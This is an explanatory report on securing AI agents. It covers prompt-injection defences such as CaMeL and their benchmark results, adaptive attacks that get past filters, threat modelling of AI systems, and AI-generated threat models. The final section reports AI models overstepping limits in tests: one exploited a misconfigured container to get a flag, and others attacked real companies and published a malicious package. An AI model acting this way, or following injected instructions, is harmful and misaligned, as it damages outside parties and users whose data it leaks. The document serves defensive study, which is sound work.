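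This approach also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 tasks that needed only simple file reads and writes. In four runs out of ten, the agent used a general command tool instead. When a file contained injected instructions, it behaved unsafely in nine runs out of ten. The experiment is tiny, but a policy that withheld the command tool would have stopped the agent from misusing it in either case.

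Supporters also point out that people can inspect a policy. An engineer can explain why the monitor refused an action and compare the rules with a specification. Removing a permission cannot make a forbidden action possible if the monitor works correctly. Retraining a model, however, may fix one weakness and introduce another.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

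| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A malicious user can trigger another action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of steps before it reads outside text | Changing the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
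| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Changing the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Changing the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influencing the action that the model chose before the deletion |

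For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but its author could have done that anyway by writing a fake invoice. The file cannot make the agent send other files to a stranger.

All six designs prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

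A simpler rule, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison in 2025, is never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An injection needs all three to steal data. Claude Code had access to secret keys, a stranger's code file and the ping command, and removing any one would have prevented the theft. But its designers probably thought they had controlled outside communication, so the rule works only if the team knows what each tool can do. The rule does not stop an agent from deleting files, and it prohibits an assistant that reads and answers email unsupervised.

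David C recommends a related rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools the company would give a stranger.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known system for enforcing a policy outside the model is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

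1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter stores the messages under the name `messages`, with a tag that records where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees their contents.
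4. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from untrusted text.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy for the sending tool. The policy is a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

An attacker who posts in the channel can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but cannot add a step to the program. The tags are meant to guard against the wrong address. If the policy forbids sending messages to an address from an untrusted source, the attack fails, but the user's request also fails because the only copy of Bob's address is in the channel.

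Such refusals mean that CaMeL completes fewer tasks. The standard benchmark, AgentDojo, gives agents tasks such as banking, messaging and travel planning, and places injections in some of the text they read. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67 per cent of the tasks, and attribute many of the failures to the way it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

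*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of ten defences, was less favourable about CaMeL's effect on task completion. It found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models CaMeL also caused the largest drop in tasks completed when there was no attack. Another defence, DRIFT, reduced completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, so CaMeL must have reduced it by more than DRIFT did on at least one of those two models.

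Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, and the five models in the comparison were small or cheap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that its cost tended to fall as the models became more capable.

*INFUSE* (2026) reported a worse result with agents that run shell commands. A gate modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks succeeded, and only a specially trained model brought a measurable improvement. But the gate only checked commands against a policy fixed in advance, and lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The result therefore shows the risk of copying CaMeL only in part, and is weak evidence about CaMeL itself.

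### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this assumption fails when the "user" is another agent. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection: a coordinator that took the request, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of some job applications.

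An injection in the database did not affect the agent that read it or the coordinator, because both treated it as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it wrote a new program that included the attacker's step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent was secure by CaMeL's definition, but the system as a whole was not. Hernan and colleagues had given a similar warning about joining components.

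The repair resembles a prepared statement in that agents send instructions through one channel and untrusted values through another, so the receiving agent plans its work without seeing the values. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the two channels. Separate protection still offered no guarantee against an attack designed to exploit the boundary between agents.

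### Training models to resist

The alternative is to train the model to ignore malicious instructions. Developers reward it for prioritising messages from trusted sources, or repeatedly attack it and train it on the attacks that succeed. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent after finding a new class of injections in its own testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

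The best argument for this approach is that a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. It must read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a bug report, which discovers that the bug depends on another and sensibly summarises both. A user may also delegate the choice of action entirely by asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list. A rule against obeying outside text would make these tasks impossible. A model can consider whether a new instruction fits what the user wanted, a judgement that is difficult to express in a fixed policy.

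*Learning to Inject* (2026) similarly argues that CaMeL and other systems that plan first give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. It also found that models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which interrupted the attacks. Training models to ask before sensitive operations might therefore be a useful defence, but Ma and colleagues cite a study in which agents became much easier to attack while seeking clarification.

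Training has clearly made some models more resistant to attack. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a standard hand-written attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. The same attack succeeded 43 to 88 per cent of the time against the older GPT-4o-mini, depending on the type of task.

Developers now publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported the 2026 figures below. An indirect attack comes through material the agent reads, such as a web page, and a direct attack comes from the user.

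| Model and month | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Programming, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
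| Claude Fable 5, June | Programming, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The corresponding programming figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent, about five times that of Fable 5. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

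The companies used different tests, so these figures cannot rank their models. They do show how much depends on the setting and on the attacker's patience. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁵ ≈ 0.99

The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, lower than the formula predicts, so some of the test cases evidently resisted repeated attack. But an attacker who can post text on many web pages can easily make many attempts, so a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection.

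### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Milad Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, tested twelve defences against attackers who knew how each one worked and adapted their attacks to it. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack, including a lot of computing power and sometimes access to the model's internals. People helped to write many of the attacks.

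Ma and colleagues tried a weaker and cheaper attacker. It did not know which defence it faced and could observe only how often an injection worked. A language model studied the results, guessed why the attempts had failed and wrote a new version, six times in all. These are the results for filters, which screen text before an agent based on GPT-4o-mini reads it:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
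|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The filters did worst when the user had left the model to choose what to do. PIGuard let through 54.2 per cent of the adaptive attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3 per cent when the user had spelled out exactly what to do. An entry that an attacker adds to a to-do list can look identical to a real one, with no suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

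DRIFT restricts an agent to the actions that the user's request seems to need, but it also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the request. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL checks where a value came from, so rewording an injection does not help the attacker if the policy is correct.

These experiments are good evidence against relying on a filter alone, but weaker evidence about the newest trained models, because the filter results above come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was easy to fool. On the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6 per cent of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* nevertheless conjectures that a persistent attacker will always get past defences that depend on a model. It cites the record so far and the similar history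 of image classifiers, whose defences attackers repeatedly broke. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but designers of systems that handle medical records or payments would be unwise to assume it is false.

### Trusting the policy

Enforcement outside the model is an example of what Loscocco and colleagues call trust relocation. The designer has to trust the policy and the software that enforces it, instead of trusting the model to resist injections. That software can also fail, as it did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, when agents escaped from isolated test systems. Even if the software works correctly, the policy may not match what the user meant.

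Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, and no injection can change the recipient. But an attacker who can add a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email. The boss may receive a false schedule or an insult from the user's own address, even though every action was on the approved list.

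A policy that checks one action at a time can also miss the combined effect of several actions. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL checks each call as it happens and has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task. If the cinema chain gave CaMeL a policy of "no more than fifteen seats without a deposit", an agent could still make forty bookings of fifteen seats each. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire program before it runs and can require, for instance, that a security team's agent always get approval before it disconnects a computer, but someone still has to think of the rule.

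An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can decide in advance what permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks a browsing agent to post the comment "we're done" on problem 745 in a project. The right policy lets the agent open that problem's page and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same problem, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it has read a page that an attacker may have edited. Starting afresh for the second request would be safe, but the agent would lose what it has learned.

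Writing a new policy by hand for each request would take longer than many of the tasks. A language model could write it, but the designer would then have to trust a model again. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor built on a model is right 99 per cent of the time, attackers can look for the other 1 per cent. Some instructions are also hard to turn into exact rules. What "Don't share anything sensitive" rules out depends on whether the agent is writing to the user's doctor or the user's employer.

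*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a formal policy translated from the user's words should permit and forbid the same actions as those words in every situation the agent could reach. It acknowledges that no automatic procedure can check this with certainty, because the words are ambiguous. The paper also favours combining the two approaches, with models planning and a separate mechanism enforcing limits.

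The agent could ask the user whenever the policy is unclear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so designers have good reason to limit the number of questions. Claude Code's approval list reduced that number, and it let ping run without asking the user.

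## From 2023: threat modelling of AI systems and by AI systems

Threat modelling should catch oversights like Claude Code's automatic approval of ping before a product ships. But Microsoft developed STRIDE for software whose behaviour programmers had written down, and its six categories fit less well when part of the system is a learned model. From 2023, as companies added language models to their products, security groups published guides and catalogues for these systems. Researchers also began to test whether language models could do threat modelling themselves.

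### What a learned model changes

Nobody specifies what a language model should do with every possible input. Its developers train it on examples, measure how it behaves and train it again. In Jackson's scheme, a statement such as "the model ignores instructions in emails" therefore belongs with the assumptions about the world (W), not in the specification (S). The model is more like an employee than a program in this way, because written instructions make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it.

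The behaviour can also differ from one run to the next, and each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. According to *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), this complicates security modelling. The paper therefore analyses single moments at which the model could go wrong, which it calls "threat snapshots", instead of an agent's whole course of action.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose an assistant mishandles one email in a thousand. It has about a 95 per cent chance of passing a test with 50 emails (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it then handles 40 emails a day for each of 200 employees, it will mishandle about eight a day, even without an attacker.

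Attackers who can add text to a model's training data may also be able to influence how the model later behaves, an attack called data poisoning. A data-flow diagram of the finished product will not show this, because the training happened earlier, often at another company.

An agent's output can also be an action, so a mistaken sentence may be in a message that someone has already received. The permissions an agent needs also change with each request, as they did for the browsing agent in the previous section, so a team can't decide permanently whether it may send email.

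### What the guides add to STRIDE

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019) was the forerunner. It moved the trust boundary by telling teams to assume that attackers had poisoned their training data, and even compromised the data's supplier, and to ask how they would detect this. It also added training data stores to the threat model. The guidance predates today's agents and offers little help with outputs that trigger actions.

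MITRE's ATLAS, which grew out of a 2020 project with Microsoft and other companies, catalogues techniques used against AI systems. It groups them by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. STRIDE, by contrast, names kinds of threat but does not describe how an attacker gets from one step to the next.

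The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which McGraw co-founded, published an architectural risk analysis of large language models in January 2024. The analysis divides a model into components, from the raw training data to the output, and examines what could go wrong in each. It lists 81 risks, 23 of which come from decisions that the model's maker made and its customers cannot see. Several risks need no attacker, such as "recursive pollution", in which models learn from flawed text that other models wrote.

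OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, first published in 2023, ranks prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", a failure of least privilege in which a model is given more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. In 2025 OWASP added a guide to threats against agents, including attacks on an agent's memory, misuse of its tools, and attempts to overwhelm the people who approve its actions.

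Other projects modify STRIDE itself. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, and trains models to spot threats in architecture diagrams. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps the original six and reinterprets each for language models. Its severity score for attacks that waste a model's tokens rises when the attacker needs no special privileges, which shows why a team shouldn't copy scores from a catalogue.

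*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, assigns duties to particular organisations. ETSI first issued the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted an updated version in December as a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard builds on British and American guidelines and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It has 13 principles, which the April version divided into 72 trackable principles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

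Some of the requirements address the problems described above. Whoever builds or runs an AI system must:

- analyse threats, and do so again whenever a new setting or configuration option appears;
- give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess their risk;
- manage the risk of abilities that the product does not use, such as a model's ability to read images in a product that handles only text.

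ETSI also says that developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests, and that threat models should cover attacks specific to AI. In a standard, "should" is weaker than "shall". ETSI's examples of these attacks are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about the training data. The introduction mentions prompt injection, but these examples don't include it.

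Some companies that sell AI security products also publish catalogues of attacks. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They also rate Cisco's framework and existing ones on seven points, such as coverage of supply chains and of several agents working together. Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. The gaps they identify may be real, but the ratings are weak evidence because Cisco is comparing its own framework with its rivals'.

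### An email assistant, worked through

Suppose the cinema chain gives its head-office staff an AI assistant that reads the user's email, searches company files and can send messages. The chain rents the model from an AI company, which runs it on its own computers. Requirement R is that the assistant sends only what its user wants to send, and reveals information only to people who should see it.

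The diagram has three external entities: the user, outsiders who send email, and the colleagues and suppliers who add documents to the company files. There are two processes, the model and an ordinary program that runs the assistant, and two data stores, the mailbox and the files. Nine data flows connect them:

1. Outsiders send email to the mailbox.
2. Colleagues and suppliers add documents to the files.
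3. The user sends the program a request.
4. The program fetches emails from the mailbox.
5. The program fetches documents from the files.
6. The program sends the model its instructions, the request, the emails and the documents as one text.
7. The model returns text, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool.
8. The program shows the user the answer.
9. The program sends messages to colleagues and outsiders.

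The STRIDE formula then gives 2 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 3 × (2 + 9) = 51 element-threat pairs.

One trust boundary separates the company from outsiders, another separates it from the AI company, and a third separates the user's words from everyone else's. The program can track who wrote what until flow 6, where it joins everything into one text and only labels show who wrote each part. In flow 7, that text can lead to actions.

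Hernan and colleagues treat everything beyond a trust boundary as an external entity, and the STRIDE chart lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities. A team that drew the model as an external entity on its diagram would skip elevation of privilege, the natural category for prompt injection. It is safer to draw the model as a process and consider all six threats.

The team next lists what the design relies on and asks what would happen if each assumption were false.

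| Assumption | If it is false | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model takes orders only from the user | A stranger's email makes it search the files and send out what it finds | After reading anyone else's text, the assistant can send only to people the user named, unless the user approves |
| 2. The user is entitled to see every file that the search returns | Salaries from a forgotten folder appear in an answer | The search uses the user's own permissions and covers only folders that somebody has checked |
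| 3. Everyone who adds files is honest | A supplier's price list contains hidden instructions | Documents count as other people's text, like emails |
| 4. Information can leave only through the sending tool | The program loads an image from a web address that contains private data | The program displays plain text, and the team reviews every other tool |
| 5. Users read a message before they approve it | A busy user approves a leak | The program asks rarely, and shows the real recipients and attachments |
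| 6. The model cannot follow instructions that the filter cannot read | Disguised instructions get through | No other control depends on the filter |
| 7. The model behaves as it did in testing | The AI company replaces it with a new version | The contract fixes the version, and the team repeats its tests before changing it |
| 8. Nobody poisoned the training data | A certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour | None directly, though controls 1 and 4 limit the damage |

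Assumption 2 can fail without an attacker if somebody has left a folder open to everyone by mistake. Few people look through old folders, and the chain had been relying on that, but the assistant searches all of them whenever somebody asks a question.

The control for assumption 1 has a drawback similar to CaMeL's. If the user says "reply to everyone who wrote about the Christmas party", the addresses come from other people's emails, so the program has to ask for approval. Frequent approval requests weaken assumption 5. The team could let the assistant reply to colleagues without asking, but an injected instruction could then make it send a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

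A stronger model could make assumption 6 false. Suppose the chain screens incoming email with a small filter, and an attacker writes instructions in a simple cipher. The filter misses them, but the current model can't decode them either, so the email is harmless. A year later the chain keeps the filter but switches to a better model, which decodes the same email and follows the instructions. As with the licence for Tymshare's compiler, an improvement in one place has made an assumption false elsewhere.

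The better model may also be more resistant to ordinary injections, so the same upgrade could make assumption 1 safer and assumption 6 false. The team therefore has to recheck the whole list when the model changes. The control for assumption 1 still works, because the program enforces it without having to recognise the attack.

Some risk remains, and the team should write it down:

- An outsider can still put false information into an answer. If a forged invoice gives the attacker's account number, the assistant may repeat it and the user may pay.
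- A message to a person the user named may reveal too much.
- The AI company receives private emails and documents, and the chain has only a contract to protect them.
- The chain cannot test for poisoned training data in any reliable way.

Each entry needs an owner and an event that triggers a review, such as a new tool or model. ETSI requires developers to tell the organisations that run their systems about threats the developers cannot resolve, and those organisations must then tell users. It also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. The chain might accept these risks for staff who arrange meetings, but probably shouldn't for staff who pay invoices.

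### Three published methods on a similar system

In a small German study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a company whose software reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. They reviewed the literature, chose three methods that take generative AI into account, and applied them to the software. They then compared the threats each method found with OWASP's ten for language models, one of which did not apply to this system.

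| OWASP threat | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | yes | yes | yes |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain, improper handling of output, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt, misinformation | no | no | no |

All three methods missed excessive agency and improper handling of output. In the cinema chain's assistant, the first category covers the power to send messages, and the second covers the image that leaks data. The methods did best on attacks that arrive through the model's inputs and worst on what happens after the model responds.

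Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods, which they had not used themselves. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. The study covers one system, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have made the methods look slightly worse.

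### Language models as threat modellers

A manual threat model of a bank's system can take weeks or months. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at JPMorgan Chase that produces one in minutes. The tool gives GPT-4-Turbo a diagram of the system and a series of prompts based on how the bank's own threat modellers work.

The bank tried Auspex on eight of its systems. Auspex listed about 30 threats for each system, and an expert who had already modelled that system by hand judged the list. The experts called 85 of the 246 threats (35 per cent) false positives and agreed that 142 (58 per cent) were realistic. They gave 16 threats both verdicts, so their judgements were not entirely consistent. Crossman and colleagues could not calculate what share of the experts' own threats Auspex found, because the manual threat models followed no common standard.

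*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) did have reference answers. Pairs of security engineers wrote reference threat models for its 100 designs of systems on Amazon's cloud. The data set took over 2,500 hours of expert work. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 received the code that sets up each system and had to produce a threat model. The table shows the best recall for four catalogues. GPT-4.1 achieved all four results when given three worked examples and a description of how the components connect.

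| Catalogue | Possible answers | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 6 | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 | 10 | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, a list of attackers' techniques | hundreds | 49.9% |
| CWE | hundreds | 39.1% |

The score behind the first figure appears to count categories, so a model that listed all six STRIDE threats for every system would get 100 per cent without examining any of them. When there were hundreds of possible answers, even the best model missed at least half of what the experts had listed. Munshi and colleagues report no rate of false threats. Extra material sometimes lowered the score. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, scored 56.8 per cent on STRIDE from the code alone and 19.6 per cent with the examples and the description added.

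In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two systems with biometric login against threats that human novices and experts had identified. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. Prompting made about as much difference as the model's reasoning ability.

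Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report the best results in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram. Because experts can overlook threats, the researchers used 70 known vulnerabilities in two deliberately vulnerable practice applications as their reference. For each vulnerability, an expert decided whether any threat on a tool's list described it.

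ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 and Microsoft's tool covered 39, but the 65 includes a merged result from two runs with extra documentation. With only a diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 53, which is a fairer comparison. ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten vulnerabilities in one application's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool found none of them. But Adamov and colleagues did not penalise threats that matched no known vulnerability, so a tool could have done well by listing as many threats as possible.

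Models have been unreliable at sorting threats into categories, though errors here matter less than missed threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five commercial models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72 per cent. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the exercise with eight small open models and six threats. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not reliably help.

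People can also take advice from models. In a pilot study for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), participants decided which of a set of threats were real. Two groups with a language model's advice identified an average of 8.1 and 9.4 real threats, compared with 6.0 and 7.4 in two groups without it. But they also accepted more false threats, 7.4 and 4.7 compared with 3.5 and 3.1. All 21 people with advice took the model's first answer. Only two of them had hands-on experience of security, and experts might have been more sceptical.

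GPT-5, the most capable model in these experiments, came out in August 2025. Newer models may well do better, particularly at finding the specific threats that GPT-4.1 missed.

### Catalogue entries or unstated assumptions

Most of these experiments score a model on how well it reproduces an existing catalogue of threats. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) is the clearest example. According to Crossman and colleagues, its developers used Microsoft's rule-based tool to generate threats for 50 banking systems, had experts check them, trained models on 40 of the systems and tested them on the other ten. The best version reached a precision and recall of 0.73, which mostly shows how well a language model can imitate an existing set of rules.

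The practice applications have a similar limitation. Their makers built them to teach well-known kinds of vulnerability, so finding a vulnerability in them requires knowing the kind and seeing where it applies. This is useful, and human students often fail at it, but it is a different skill from noticing that a design depends on an unstated assumption.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect models to find the second task harder. The five models tested were good at recalling security knowledge and identifying basic vulnerabilities, but much weaker at evaluating whole systems and at creative design.

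In *Leveraging LLMs for Threat Modeling*, a practitioner who writes as xvnpw tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Given no assumptions, they listed a wide variety of possible attacks, as a novice would. xvnpw suggests stating assumptions in the prompt, for example that a code scanner has already dealt with SQL injection. This shortens the list, but the model then applies the team's assumptions instead of questioning them. If the scanner missed something, the model has been instructed to leave it out. Most of the assumptions in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study also ruled threats out.

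A polished answer can also hide a weak analysis. Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, criticises a threat model that a language model produced for a magazine article. It begins with assets and likely attackers, and the blog calls it bad, outdated and "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". The blog objects partly because the threat model did not start from the four questions, which are Shostack's own method. The point about non-experts is stronger, and the pilot study supports it, since all its participants took the first advice they got.

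Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest judging a description not by its polish but by whether it fits the particular system, explains why the threat matters, identifies the design flaw and proposes a remedy. For the cinema chain, "A supplier who can add files to the shared folder can instruct the assistant" is more useful than "An attacker could tamper with emails", which fits any company, because it describes the chain's own system and leads to assumption 3.

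A better experiment would give models designs that each rest on a false assumption found in no catalogue, and count how many of those assumptions they identify. The cinema's group bookings would not work, because OWASP has published the answer and models have probably been trained on it. Until somebody runs such an experiment with current models, the evidence supports using them to check a team's list against the catalogues, but there is little evidence on whether they can find what the catalogues leave out.

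### Catalogues and box-ticking

Long catalogues may encourage teams to tick boxes. A company could write "mitigated" beside each of ETSI's principles, OWASP's threats and Cisco's 112 subtechniques without ever checking what its own assistant can send, and to whom. The three methods in the German study show how this might happen, since a team that completed any of them would have a document that looked thorough but didn't mention excessive agency.

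Language models make such documents faster to produce but not to check, so a busy team may file a threat list without reading it. If an expert needs ten minutes for each of the 30 or so threats on an Auspex list, reviewing one system takes about five hours, with about a third of that time spent on false positives.

One argument for a catalogue is that people forget important threats without one. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study neglected authentication until they had used STRIDE. One of the developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team, on its own, would have noticed data leaking through cloud services. The surveyed developers asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to the system they already used to track work. A checklist may be the only threat modelling that a small company without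 security staff does.

Both arguments are sound, and the order of work partly reconciles them. A team that draws its diagram and lists its assumptions first can then use a catalogue to find what it missed, whereas a team that starts with the catalogue will tend to see only the threats it lists. This advice rests on reasoning and on the kinds of gap in the German study, since none of these experiments compared the two orders.

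None of these guides, standards or experiments provides evidence that using it lowers the number of security incidents. Such evidence would be hard to get because it would require studying many products, and the German study had only one. Suppose one AI product in ten has a serious incident each year, and a method halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 430 products with the method and 430 without it for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

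## From 2024: test environments for AI agents that were assumed to be closed

AI developers need threat models for their own test systems as well as for their products. Developers measure how well a model can attack computers by giving it simulated ones to attack and switching off safeguards that the public version has. This is safe only if the model cannot harm anything real. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during such tests.

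### A broken container in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes an early sign of trouble. OpenAI was testing its o1-preview model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text called the flag. In one exercise, the target was a container, a closed-off compartment for running software on a shared machine, and a bug stopped it from starting. The model searched the network for the target and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the controls for the machine's containers. It used those controls to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag.

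The exercise's designers had presumably assumed that the model could reach only its target. OpenAI needed this to be true for the score to be meaningful, since the model got the flag without finding the weakness it was supposed to find. According to the card, however, the system's security did not depend on either the container or the virtual machine around it, so the misconfiguration did no harm.

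OpenAI called the behaviour benign. It also noted that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. The company said it planned harder exercises, including simulated networks.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

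| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
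| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it | Explained them away as part of the simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

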